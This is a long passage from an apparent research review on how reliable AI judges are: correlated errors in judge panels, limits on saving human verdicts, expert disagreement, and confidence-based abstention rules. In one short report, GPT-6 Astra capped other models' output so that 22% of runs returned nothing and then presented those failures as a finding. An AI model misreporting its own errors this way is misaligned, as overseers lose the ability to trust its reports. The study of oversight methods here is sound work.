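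The ordinary version was unlikely to do well in this test, because its self-review took place before the work began and could not have found missing evidence of completion. The program changed two things at once, because it looked at new evidence and could also stop the case. Salas also reports that a rule with this power, meant to spot incomplete files, blocked every file, complete or incomplete, in the first set from outside the setting where Salas wrote it.

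The table shows which kinds of independence each study tested. "Partly" means that something else changed at the same time.

| Study | Different model | Fresh context | Different evidence | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Stechly and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | No, always fresh | Partly | No |
| Dastidar | Partly | No | Yes | No |
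| Song (both studies) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* | No | No, always fresh | Yes | No |
| Salas | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Wang and colleagues tested none of the four because they analysed finished runs. Song's comparison of old and new conversations only partly tests fresh context, because the reviewer in the new conversation also could not see the original request. Song tested access to the request separately by withholding it from the outside models, and their scores changed by at most three points.

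Jin and colleagues had their checkers judge one another's mistakes. This is the cleanest test of using a different model as a check, because the context, image and instructions stayed the same. It shows that another model is less likely to accept a given mistake than the model that made it.

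## Panels of models: nine judges and about two independent votes

If another model is less likely to accept a mistake than the model that made it, a panel of several models might catch nearly every mistake. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if judges make independent errors and each is right on 68% of yes-or-no questions, the majority of a panel of nine would be right on about 87%, and the majority of a panel of 25 on about 97%. But if each judge is right less than half the time, a larger independent panel is wrong more often than a smaller one.

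### Counting effective votes

To measure how far two judges' errors overlap, mark each item 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if not, then correlate the two lists. The result is called phi. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both judges err on exactly the same items. For two judges with the same error rate *e*:

share of items both get wrong = *e*² + phi × *e* × (1 − *e*)

Two judges who each err on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. With a phi of 0.391, the average among the judges Kohli tested, both would be wrong on 17%, and when one erred, the other would err 57% of the time.

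A formula from survey research turns phi into a number of votes. Pollsters know that nine members of one household tell them less than nine strangers would. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the random variation of a single vote by *k*, but overlapping errors weaken that effect. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would vary as little as the panel does:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean phi)

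For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same overlap hardly helps.

| Judges | Effective votes at phi 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Adding more judges could never raise the panel above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Halving phi to about 0.2 would give the existing nine judges about 3.5. The formula describes how much the panel's average varies, so 2.18 votes doesn't mean that the panel's majority is as accurate as two independent judges would be.

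### Nine models and 1,000 pairs of sentences

Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%, and the nine judges averaged 67.5%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. (That is higher than the 87% above because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels.)

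All nine judges were right on 290 pairs. Given their individual accuracies, independent errors would have produced only about 29 such pairs. All nine gave the same wrong label on another 29 pairs, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and wrong about once in eleven. With independent errors, unanimous verdicts would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending a case to a person is therefore useful when the judges disagree, but unanimity is a poor reason to stop checking.

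Judges might err together because some items are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. Shared difficulty then explained about 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, and with ten groups it explained 13.5%. Human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for models, so the true share could be larger. The cause makes little difference to how often the panel's majority is wrong.

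The result also held on three other tests. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains a short story, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the 1,000 pairs above) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
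| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random left the MNLI count between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 effective votes, with an accuracy of 69.2%. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had a phi of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a phi of 0.60.

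Newer models' judgements overlap just as much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The panel was worth 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 effective votes on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

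People's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten people, which implies a phi of 0.08 to 0.16. But the ten votes were labels drawn at random from the pooled answers to each item, not the answers of a fixed group of ten people, so the estimate is weak evidence about a panel whose members have the same training or work in the same office.

### Weighting the votes

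A majority vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one, so better weighting might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, and separately gave more weight to judges who had scored well on other items with known answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any test. Reducing the weight of judges whose errors overlap raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

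Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of such a panel. The accuracy figures suggest more room for improvement than this implies. Giving all the weight to the best judge, which is also a weighting scheme, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Picking that judge requires known answers, but two of the methods also had those. Weighting by accuracy probably changed so little because a judge that is right 84% of the time gets only slightly more weight than one that is right 75% of the time.

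Leaving out the weaker judges helped more. In the study by Li and colleagues, the full panel of 32 beat the best single judge on only one of the three language tests. A panel of the five most accurate judges beat the best single judge on all three, by between 0.3 and about 1.5 percentage points. Replacing two of the five with models that ranked between 12th and 32nd added another 0.8 to 1.5 points. The replacements were less accurate but made different mistakes. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

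Open-ended constraints usually have no known answers. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weighted judges without them, by how consistent each judge was. A judge that prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A gets less weight. Eight small models compared summaries of news articles, and the resulting rankings were checked against human scores. The correlation was 0.505 for the weighted panel, 0.494 for the same ranking method without weights, and 0.504 for the best single judge.

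The weighted panel therefore matched the best judge without anyone having to know which judge was best. The method can still fail when consistent judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

### Whether ambiguous items exaggerate the overlap

Many of the sentence pairs have no clear answer. If 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, nine models that prefer the second count as all making the same error, although almost half the people agree with them. Some of the overlap arose this way. All nine of Kohli's judges missed the same 51 MNLI pairs, and 36 of those were among the third of pairs that divided people most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

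Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli counted only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, which has a fixed answer for every item, had the fewest effective votes of the four.

A factual task gave a similar result. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models check whether a product description supported a statement such as "the colour is silver". Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

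*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between repeated answers from the same model. On LLMBar, a set of paired replies designed to mislead judges, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five answers from a Qwen3 model therefore count as barely more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax model as about 1.3. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent, but the paper doesn't give the correlation between different models, so it is only weak evidence about mixed panels.

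One of the paper's examples is also a poor test of voting, because the judge, the smallest Qwen3 model, chose correctly between two replies less than half the time. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but by the jury theorem, five independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%. The paper's predictions for all its single-model panels are better evidence. On LLMBar, the median error in predicted accuracy was 7.8 points when votes were assumed to be independent and 0.8 points when the prediction allowed for their measured correlation.

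Ambiguity matters more when deciding what a panel should estimate, because on a divisive question somebody may want to know how opinion splits rather than which answer is most common. Li and colleagues compared the share of their 32 models that chose each label with the share of people who chose it. The models' shares were about as accurate as a poll of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people on the language tests, and 1.5 people on the toxic comments. If the same held for the council's briefing, asking four random residents whether it was fair would predict the town's opinion about as well as asking 32 models. Nobody has tested this on long documents, and Kohli notes that overlap may differ for open-ended work.

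### The case for a panel

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of three small models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The three models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, graded short answers against a reference answer. On two of the three sets of questions, the panel also agreed with people more closely than any of its members did, and on the third it lost narrowly to Haiku, with a kappa of 0.867 against 0.873. Kohli describes the study as comparing a panel with the average judge, which understates these results.

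GPT-4 was a weaker baseline than its reputation suggests. On one set of questions, telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's 0.763. Verga and colleagues suspect that it had been relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Other judges did this when given incorrect reference answers.

The panel also graded the models more fairly. On one set of harder questions, each judge overrated its own model's answers more than any other judge did. Pooling the verdicts reduces this bias as long as the judges don't all favour the same answers.

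The best judge is also hard to identify in advance. Kohli could identify it only after comparing every judge with the human labels, and the best judge changes from task to task. Of the 32 models that Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. In Yang and colleagues' study, three different judges came first across four datasets. A panel offers some protection against a bad choice of judge. Someone who picks a judge at random can expect average accuracy, and the panel of 32 beat that average by 2.4 to 5.3 points on the language tests.

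On product descriptions, none of the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better than the whole panel. Varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items, while one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%. An expert upheld all 100 of the unanimous verdicts audited and 288 of the 300 split ones. The audit covered only verdicts that matched the label the software had assigned when it generated the description, so each verdict had extra support that Kohli's unanimous verdicts lacked.

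The 95.0% agreement with experts reported for that panel is an overestimate. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review whenever the panel agreed with the software, so no person looked at 86% of the items. Experts did decide all 1,416 cases where the panel and the software disagreed, and the panel was right on 786 of them (56%). Those were the hardest cases, but also the ones where a reliable panel would have been most useful.

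Requiring a unanimous vote makes a panel stricter. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) accepted a database query only if every judge called it correct, then ran the query to check whether it was. Small unanimous panels of strong models let through fewer faulty queries and still accepted many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel. A unanimous panel still accepts any error that all its judges share, as happened with Rhodes's four models.

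### How many human verdicts a judge can save

Finding the best judge or measuring a panel's error rates requires human verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many of these verdicts a model judge can replace when the aim is to estimate how often an agent's work is good.

The usual method is to have the judge grade thousands of outputs, have people grade a small random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. The closer the judge's verdicts are to the human ones, the fewer human verdicts the method needs. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of each human verdict by at most

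1 / (1 − *r*²)

however many outputs it grades. The judge that passed 72 of 80 fair briefings and 8 of 20 unfair ones agreed with the experts 84% of the time, but its correlation with them was only 0.5. The factor is therefore 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. With that judge's help, 300 human verdicts would be worth at most 400.

Dorner and colleagues then showed that *r*² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the agent it grades. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed. Suppose an agent gets 90 outputs in 100 right, and its judge is also right 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches all ten faulty outputs, it also rejects ten good ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and human verdicts are needed to discover that. The factor here is 1.8.

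In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor was nearly always below two and often well below it. The clearest exception was a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B, graded by the best models of the time. The limit also rises when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could at most cut the number of human verdicts needed to a quarter.

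The same limit applies to a panel, because the proof makes no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdict. If the majority vote of nine models is right no more often than the agent, the panel can at best halve the human work.

New agents are the hardest to evaluate this way because they may be better than any available judge. Without human verdicts to correct it, a weaker judge can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge grades several agents on yes-or-no questions, using its own answers as the key. If the agents get every question right that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes and ranks the best agent last.

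## Where only expert opinion exists: research proposals, reviews and legal work

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes the human verdicts are correct. That is reasonable when people can find the right answer, but nobody knows in advance which of two research proposals will lead to better work, and experts who read both often disagree. A judge's score on such proposals measures only how often the judge agrees with particular experts, and interpreting it requires knowing how often those experts agree with one another.

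### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team discarded the poor questions, added some of its own, and had Opus write three new proposals for each of the 45 final questions.

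Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise that figure. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, the researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met that condition.

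Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

The human score on this test is an estimate, because nobody took the test as the models did. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one of the two scores given by researchers who had not discussed it with the author of the label. The proposal with the higher score was the one the label preferred in 77% of cases, across 85 pairs, excluding ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover pairs in which somebody saw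 a clear difference, so they overstate how often experts would agree about two ordinary proposals.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs. The worst scored about 41%.

### What 92 pairs can distinguish

A model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs 95% of the time, so Fable's score was at the edge of what luck could explain. It was also the highest of many scores, and if 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would reach 60% about 40% of the time. Proposals also appear in more than one pair, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 separate comparisons would.

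Two models with unrelated errors would have to score about 14 points apart for the difference to mean much. The 17-point gap between Fable and the researchers is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. The two models' scores show no sign that general progress has carried over to this task. But the test is too small to rank most of the models, and even the lowest score, about 41%, could be the result of guessing.

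Fable's mistakes are better evidence that it wasn't guessing. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score implies that it matched the experts on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would average nine. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations relied on the question in 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points. In this small sample, part of the problem was that the models applied a criterion the experts had set aside.

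A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough to base their judgements on. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal in total, and the commenter noted that Fable apparently couldn't search the web. The objection applies to the researchers' labels as much as to the models' judgements, since a researcher with more time might prefer the other proposal.

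### How disagreement limits a score

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *a* is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A perfect judge, which always picks the better proposal, matches an expert's label only when the expert is right, which happens with probability *q*. Solving for *q* gives

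expected score of a perfect judge = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If experts agree 77% of the time, a perfect judge would score about 87%. If they agree 53% of the time, as the researchers did at first, it would score about 62%. Without the filtering, the test could hardly have distinguished a perfect judge from a poor one. The formula also shows that a judge can score above 77%, matching the experts' labels more often than the experts match one another.

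Filtering removes the close cases, which may be the ones where someone deciding which research to fund needs the most help. The formula also fails if the experts share a prejudice. They would then agree often, and a judge that avoided the prejudice would score lower for disagreeing with them.

Law examiners in Germany also disagree about grades. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's mean.

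When grades vary this much, it makes more sense to ask whether a judge differs from human graders more than they differ from one another than to ask whether it gives the right grade. Nagl and colleagues did this with 45 solutions to 15 legal cases. People wrote a third of the solutions unaided and a third with AI help, and models wrote the rest. Three people graded each solution without knowing its origin. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a kappa of 0.60 with the human graders, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.76.

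They also ran a replacement test, which leaves out one human grader at a time and checks, roughly, whether the judge comes as close to the remaining graders as that person did. Two of six judges, from different companies, passed on human-written solutions. The result doesn't extend to model-written solutions, which are what someone checking an agent needs graded. One possible reason is that models write fluently even when they skip a step in a legal argument, and Nagl and colleagues point out that fluent writing can hide the gap.

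Passing a replacement test is also easier when the human graders disagree more, because the judge only has to be as consistent as they are. A pass shows that replacing one grader with the judge would do little harm to the existing grading, but not that the grading is good.

The legal judges had more help than the models in *TASTE*. They received an expert's solution to each case, and 90 of the 100 marks were for identifiable steps in the argument. Judges of literature reviews have less to check against. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people who had written AI papers to compare draft reviews on topics they knew. The experts chose the better draft on five qualities, including how well it supported its claims and how useful it was overall. Ordinary model judges' rankings correlated with the experts' at only 0.467. The models and experts differed most over how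 well a draft organized its field and whether it suggested worthwhile research. Adding more model judges might not have exposed this, because different models' errors overlap.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a judge examples of similar comparisons, along with research gaps people had identified. The correlation for overall usefulness rose to 0.79, which they describe as comparable to the experts' consistency with one another. Examples worked less well in *TASTE*, where they helped only some models, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The gaps may explain why the judge did better on literature reviews, since they gave it information about the field as well as about the experts' preferences.

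More expert labels can improve a judge's estimate of what experts think, but they can't remove disagreement among the experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate the judge's uncertainty about expert opinion from that disagreement. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how labels would split on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Its errors were three times as large as sampling error would explain, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

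Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of the items for further labelling. Choosing those for which the judge seemed to lack the most information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most uncertainty of both kinds combined. Picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well, so the statistical model has not yet shown a clear benefit on real data. It is still useful to separate missing information from disagreement among experts. If experts are split 60 to 40 on whether a disclosure is adequate, a judge that reports the split is correct, and adding a sixth expert to a panel of five would not settle the question.

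### Work graded by the people who would use it

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, grade models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work, using the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

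*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone who used the index to choose between them would have missed a large difference in the quality of this work.

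Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Jin and colleagues' medical checkers were similarly lenient with their own mistakes, but those questions had right answers. At Epoch, staff opinion determines which work is "better", so the models' preference could reflect a different taste, though the faults from the October round make it unlikely that taste is the full explanation. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models.

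### When an expert's verdict is a reference

An expert had to notice that error, but anyone can confirm it by looking at the settings and the empty answers. In the same round, Hong and colleagues also faulted a chart by Fable 5.1, which they considered too cluttered. The task was to make a chart in Epoch's style, and Epoch decides what its style is, so its verdict settles whether the chart passed. Designers elsewhere might disagree, and the verdict doesn't settle whether the chart would be good for other readers.

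An expert's verdict can therefore serve as a reference in two cases. The expert may know something that the model being checked did not, and that other experts would accept once they saw it. Or the work may be required to satisfy this particular expert or client. Otherwise, the verdict is a second judgement. It may be a very good one, but another expert with the same material could reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

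Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the causes of disagreement in the discussions recorded in *TASTE*. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or doubts about how fully a proposal had to answer its question. More time, better writing or clearer instructions could remove most of these disagreements. In a further 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that experiments might one day settle, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. But in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no further evidence would have forced them to agree. The remaining 19% had other causes.

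Nagl and colleagues made a similar distinction when they measured agreement among the law graders. They excluded grades from the people who had written the cases, because those people knew the intended solution. The case writers' grades are therefore closer to an answer key than the three blind reviewers' grades are.

It also matters whether experts judge a plan before or after seeing its results. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot unsound research plans, using 1,099 real proposals with labels derived from peer reviews. For 327 of them, experts also judged the proposal alone. A reviewer who has read the finished paper may know how the plan turned out, but these experts had to forecast it, as the model does.

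Sometimes evaluators can wait for the result instead of forecasting it. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem, let them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and scored them on how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Over eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human expert, although the margin of error runs from slightly less than the expert's amount to under a quarter of it. A low match with experts' preferences is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would do the research. This is compatible with *TASTE*, because Sherburn supplied the problems, and choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of what makes a proposal good.

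The council could ask a transport engineer to check its briefing. If the engineer points out the missing comparison with other streets, the councillors can confirm this in the trial report. But the engineer's view that the safety gains would justify longer journeys would be another opinion.

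## Abstaining at a set error rate: judge, retrieve or abstain

A council can't ask a transport engineer to read every briefing, so somebody has to decide which of a judge's verdicts to use and which to pass to a person. The cost formula from *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* leads to a simple rule for this. If *p* is the probability that a verdict is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *H* the cost of handing the case on, the judge should abstain when

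(1 − *p*) × *W* > *H*

or, in other words, when the chance of error is greater than *H* / *W*. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. It applies equally to an agent that has to decide whether to act, where *W* might be the cost of a payment that nobody can recall.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs the council £200 in corrections and a councillor's review costs £30. The judge should abstain when its chance of error is above 15%. If it is 90% sure, using the verdict costs £20 on average, which is cheaper than a review. If it is 80% sure, using the verdict costs £40 on average, so the council should pay for a review. Councillors also make mistakes. If they misjudge one briefing in ten, a review costs an average of £50 (£30 plus a tenth of £200), so the judge should abstain only when its chance of error is above 25%.

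The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose passing a slanted briefing costs £500, failing a fair one costs £50 and a review costs £30. The judge should then pass a briefing that is more than 94% likely to be fair, fail one that is less than 60% likely to be fair, and send anything in between for review.

### What the rule needs from a confidence score

Chow's rule works only if the judge's confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence, but only 80 are right. Under the rule, the council uses them all, because a 5% risk is below the 15% threshold. The 20 mistakes cost £4,000, whereas handing on all 100 cases would have cost £3,000.

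Labelled cases can correct this by showing, for example, that a reported 95% really means 80%. But the correction doesn't help the council choose which verdicts to use if right and wrong ones get the same scores. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet the council can only use all of its verdicts or none.

A judge's stated confidence can be close to its accuracy on average and still not help tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asked four open models which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, and how confident they were. On one set of replies, Llama 3.1 70B was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence was within about 7 percentage points of its accuracy on average. But when one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence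 only about 47% of the time, no better than chance. Across the four models and three sets of replies, this figure ranged from 45% to 50%.

Those models date from 2024, but Lail found a similar problem in GPT-5.6 Terra. The model predicted how 500 weighted three-sided dice would fall, using descriptions that varied in detail. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when the description made its forecasts almost exact. The 91 may reflect confidence that an even split is the best forecast for an unknown die, which is true. A rule that treats 91 as "probably right" would still use the bad forecasts and send the good ones to a person.

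For this reason, researchers often ignore a judge's stated confidence and look instead at the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict. Not every commercial model provides these probabilities.

### Judging alone, searching, then abstaining

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), the same three researchers described a judge that grades short factual answers without an answer key. The judge can look things up before it abstains.

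1. The judge reads the question and the answer and replies "True" or "False". Software measures how evenly the judge's probability is split between the two words. This measure, called entropy, is zero when the judge is certain and highest at 50–50. If it is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question and shows the judge the titles and snippets of the top three results. The judge decides again, and the new verdict stands if its entropy is below a second threshold.
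3. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains and the system marks the case for a person.

The researchers tested four small open judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four public collections. Nobody reviewed the cases on which the judges abstained, so the study measures how often the released verdicts were wrong but not how well the whole arrangement would work.

To set the thresholds, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the correct ones on half of the questions in each collection. For every possible pair of thresholds, they counted how many verdicts the pair would release and how many of those would be wrong. They then chose the pair that released the most verdicts while keeping the error rate within a limit, such as 20%.

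A group of verdicts can contain few errors by luck, so the observed error rate can be lower than the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) allows for this by calculating an upper bound, which is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For example, if two of 100 released verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 2% but the upper bound is about 6.2%. A pair of thresholds qualifies only if its upper bound is within the limit.

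The calculation is simplest when there are no errors at all. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance that *m* verdicts in a row are right is 0.95 to the power of *m*. To claim an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05

If a judge's true error rate is 5%, the chance that it makes no errors is 5.1% over 58 verdicts and 4.8% over 59. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% therefore takes 59 verdicts without an error. With one error it takes 93 verdicts, and with two it takes 124. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299 verdicts without an error. Only released verdicts count, so a judge that releases one verdict in ten needs about 590 labelled cases to produce 59.

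### What the web search added

The table shows error rates and coverage (the share of cases that got a verdict) when Qwen3-8B judged answers that Qwen3-8B had also written.

| Questions | Error rate if it always searches and never abstains | Coverage without search, 20% limit | Coverage with search, 20% limit | Coverage with search, 10% limit | Coverage with search, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
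| TriviaQA | 16% | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| PopQA | 12% | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | 21% | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82% at the 20% error limit. It also raised the judge's accuracy before any abstention from 54% to 79%. That left an error rate of 21%, so the judge had to withhold only the worst cases to meet the limit. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it was accurate enough to release every verdict. The 20% results are therefore better evidence of how search improves a judge than of how well a judge selects verdicts to withhold.

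At the 5% limit, the judges mostly couldn't pick out a group of verdicts with so few errors. Coverage never exceeded 21% for any combination of judge, collection and answering model, and it was 2% or less for most of them.

Some of the gain at 20% may not have come from the evidence. As a control, the researchers gave the judge the instructions for using search results but left the results blank. On HotpotQA, this alone raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. The paper says that the versions without search reached at most 7%. That is true of a judge asked to check its own verdict, but this control reached 57%. The control may have raised coverage because a judge that finds no support for an answer leans towards "False", and many of a small model's answers are false. The paper doesn't report this control for NQ-Open, so we don't know how much of the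 rise from 7% to 82% came from the search results.

Searching made the judge less certain in 14% of cases on PopQA and 29% on HotpotQA, often when the snippets were only partly relevant or the sources disagreed. The added doubt can help when the first verdict was wrong, and the second threshold stops the judge from releasing a verdict just because it has searched. But a judge that is confidently wrong at the start never searches. Without evidence, one judge stated that the flag of Chad is a solid green rectangle. Search results pointed it to Libya's former flag, but in normal use it would have searched only if its entropy had been above the first threshold. This is one argument for consulting a reference first.

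Search results also change, so thresholds set on one day's results might not suit another's. About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On average, 47% of the pages in either the old or new top three appeared in both for TriviaQA, and 40% for HotpotQA (two shared pages out of three would give 50%). With the old thresholds and the new results, the average error rate stayed below every limit. Coverage at the 20% limit stayed at 100% on TriviaQA and fell from 74% to 72% on HotpotQA. The questions, answers and judge stayed the same, so this tested only the effect of changes in search results.

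### What the guarantee leaves out

The Clopper-Pearson bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The researchers instead searched through as many as a million pairs and kept the one that released the most verdicts. With that many pairs, some will look safe by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistaken claim by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, claiming an error rate of at most 5% would then require 328 correct verdicts in a row instead of 59.

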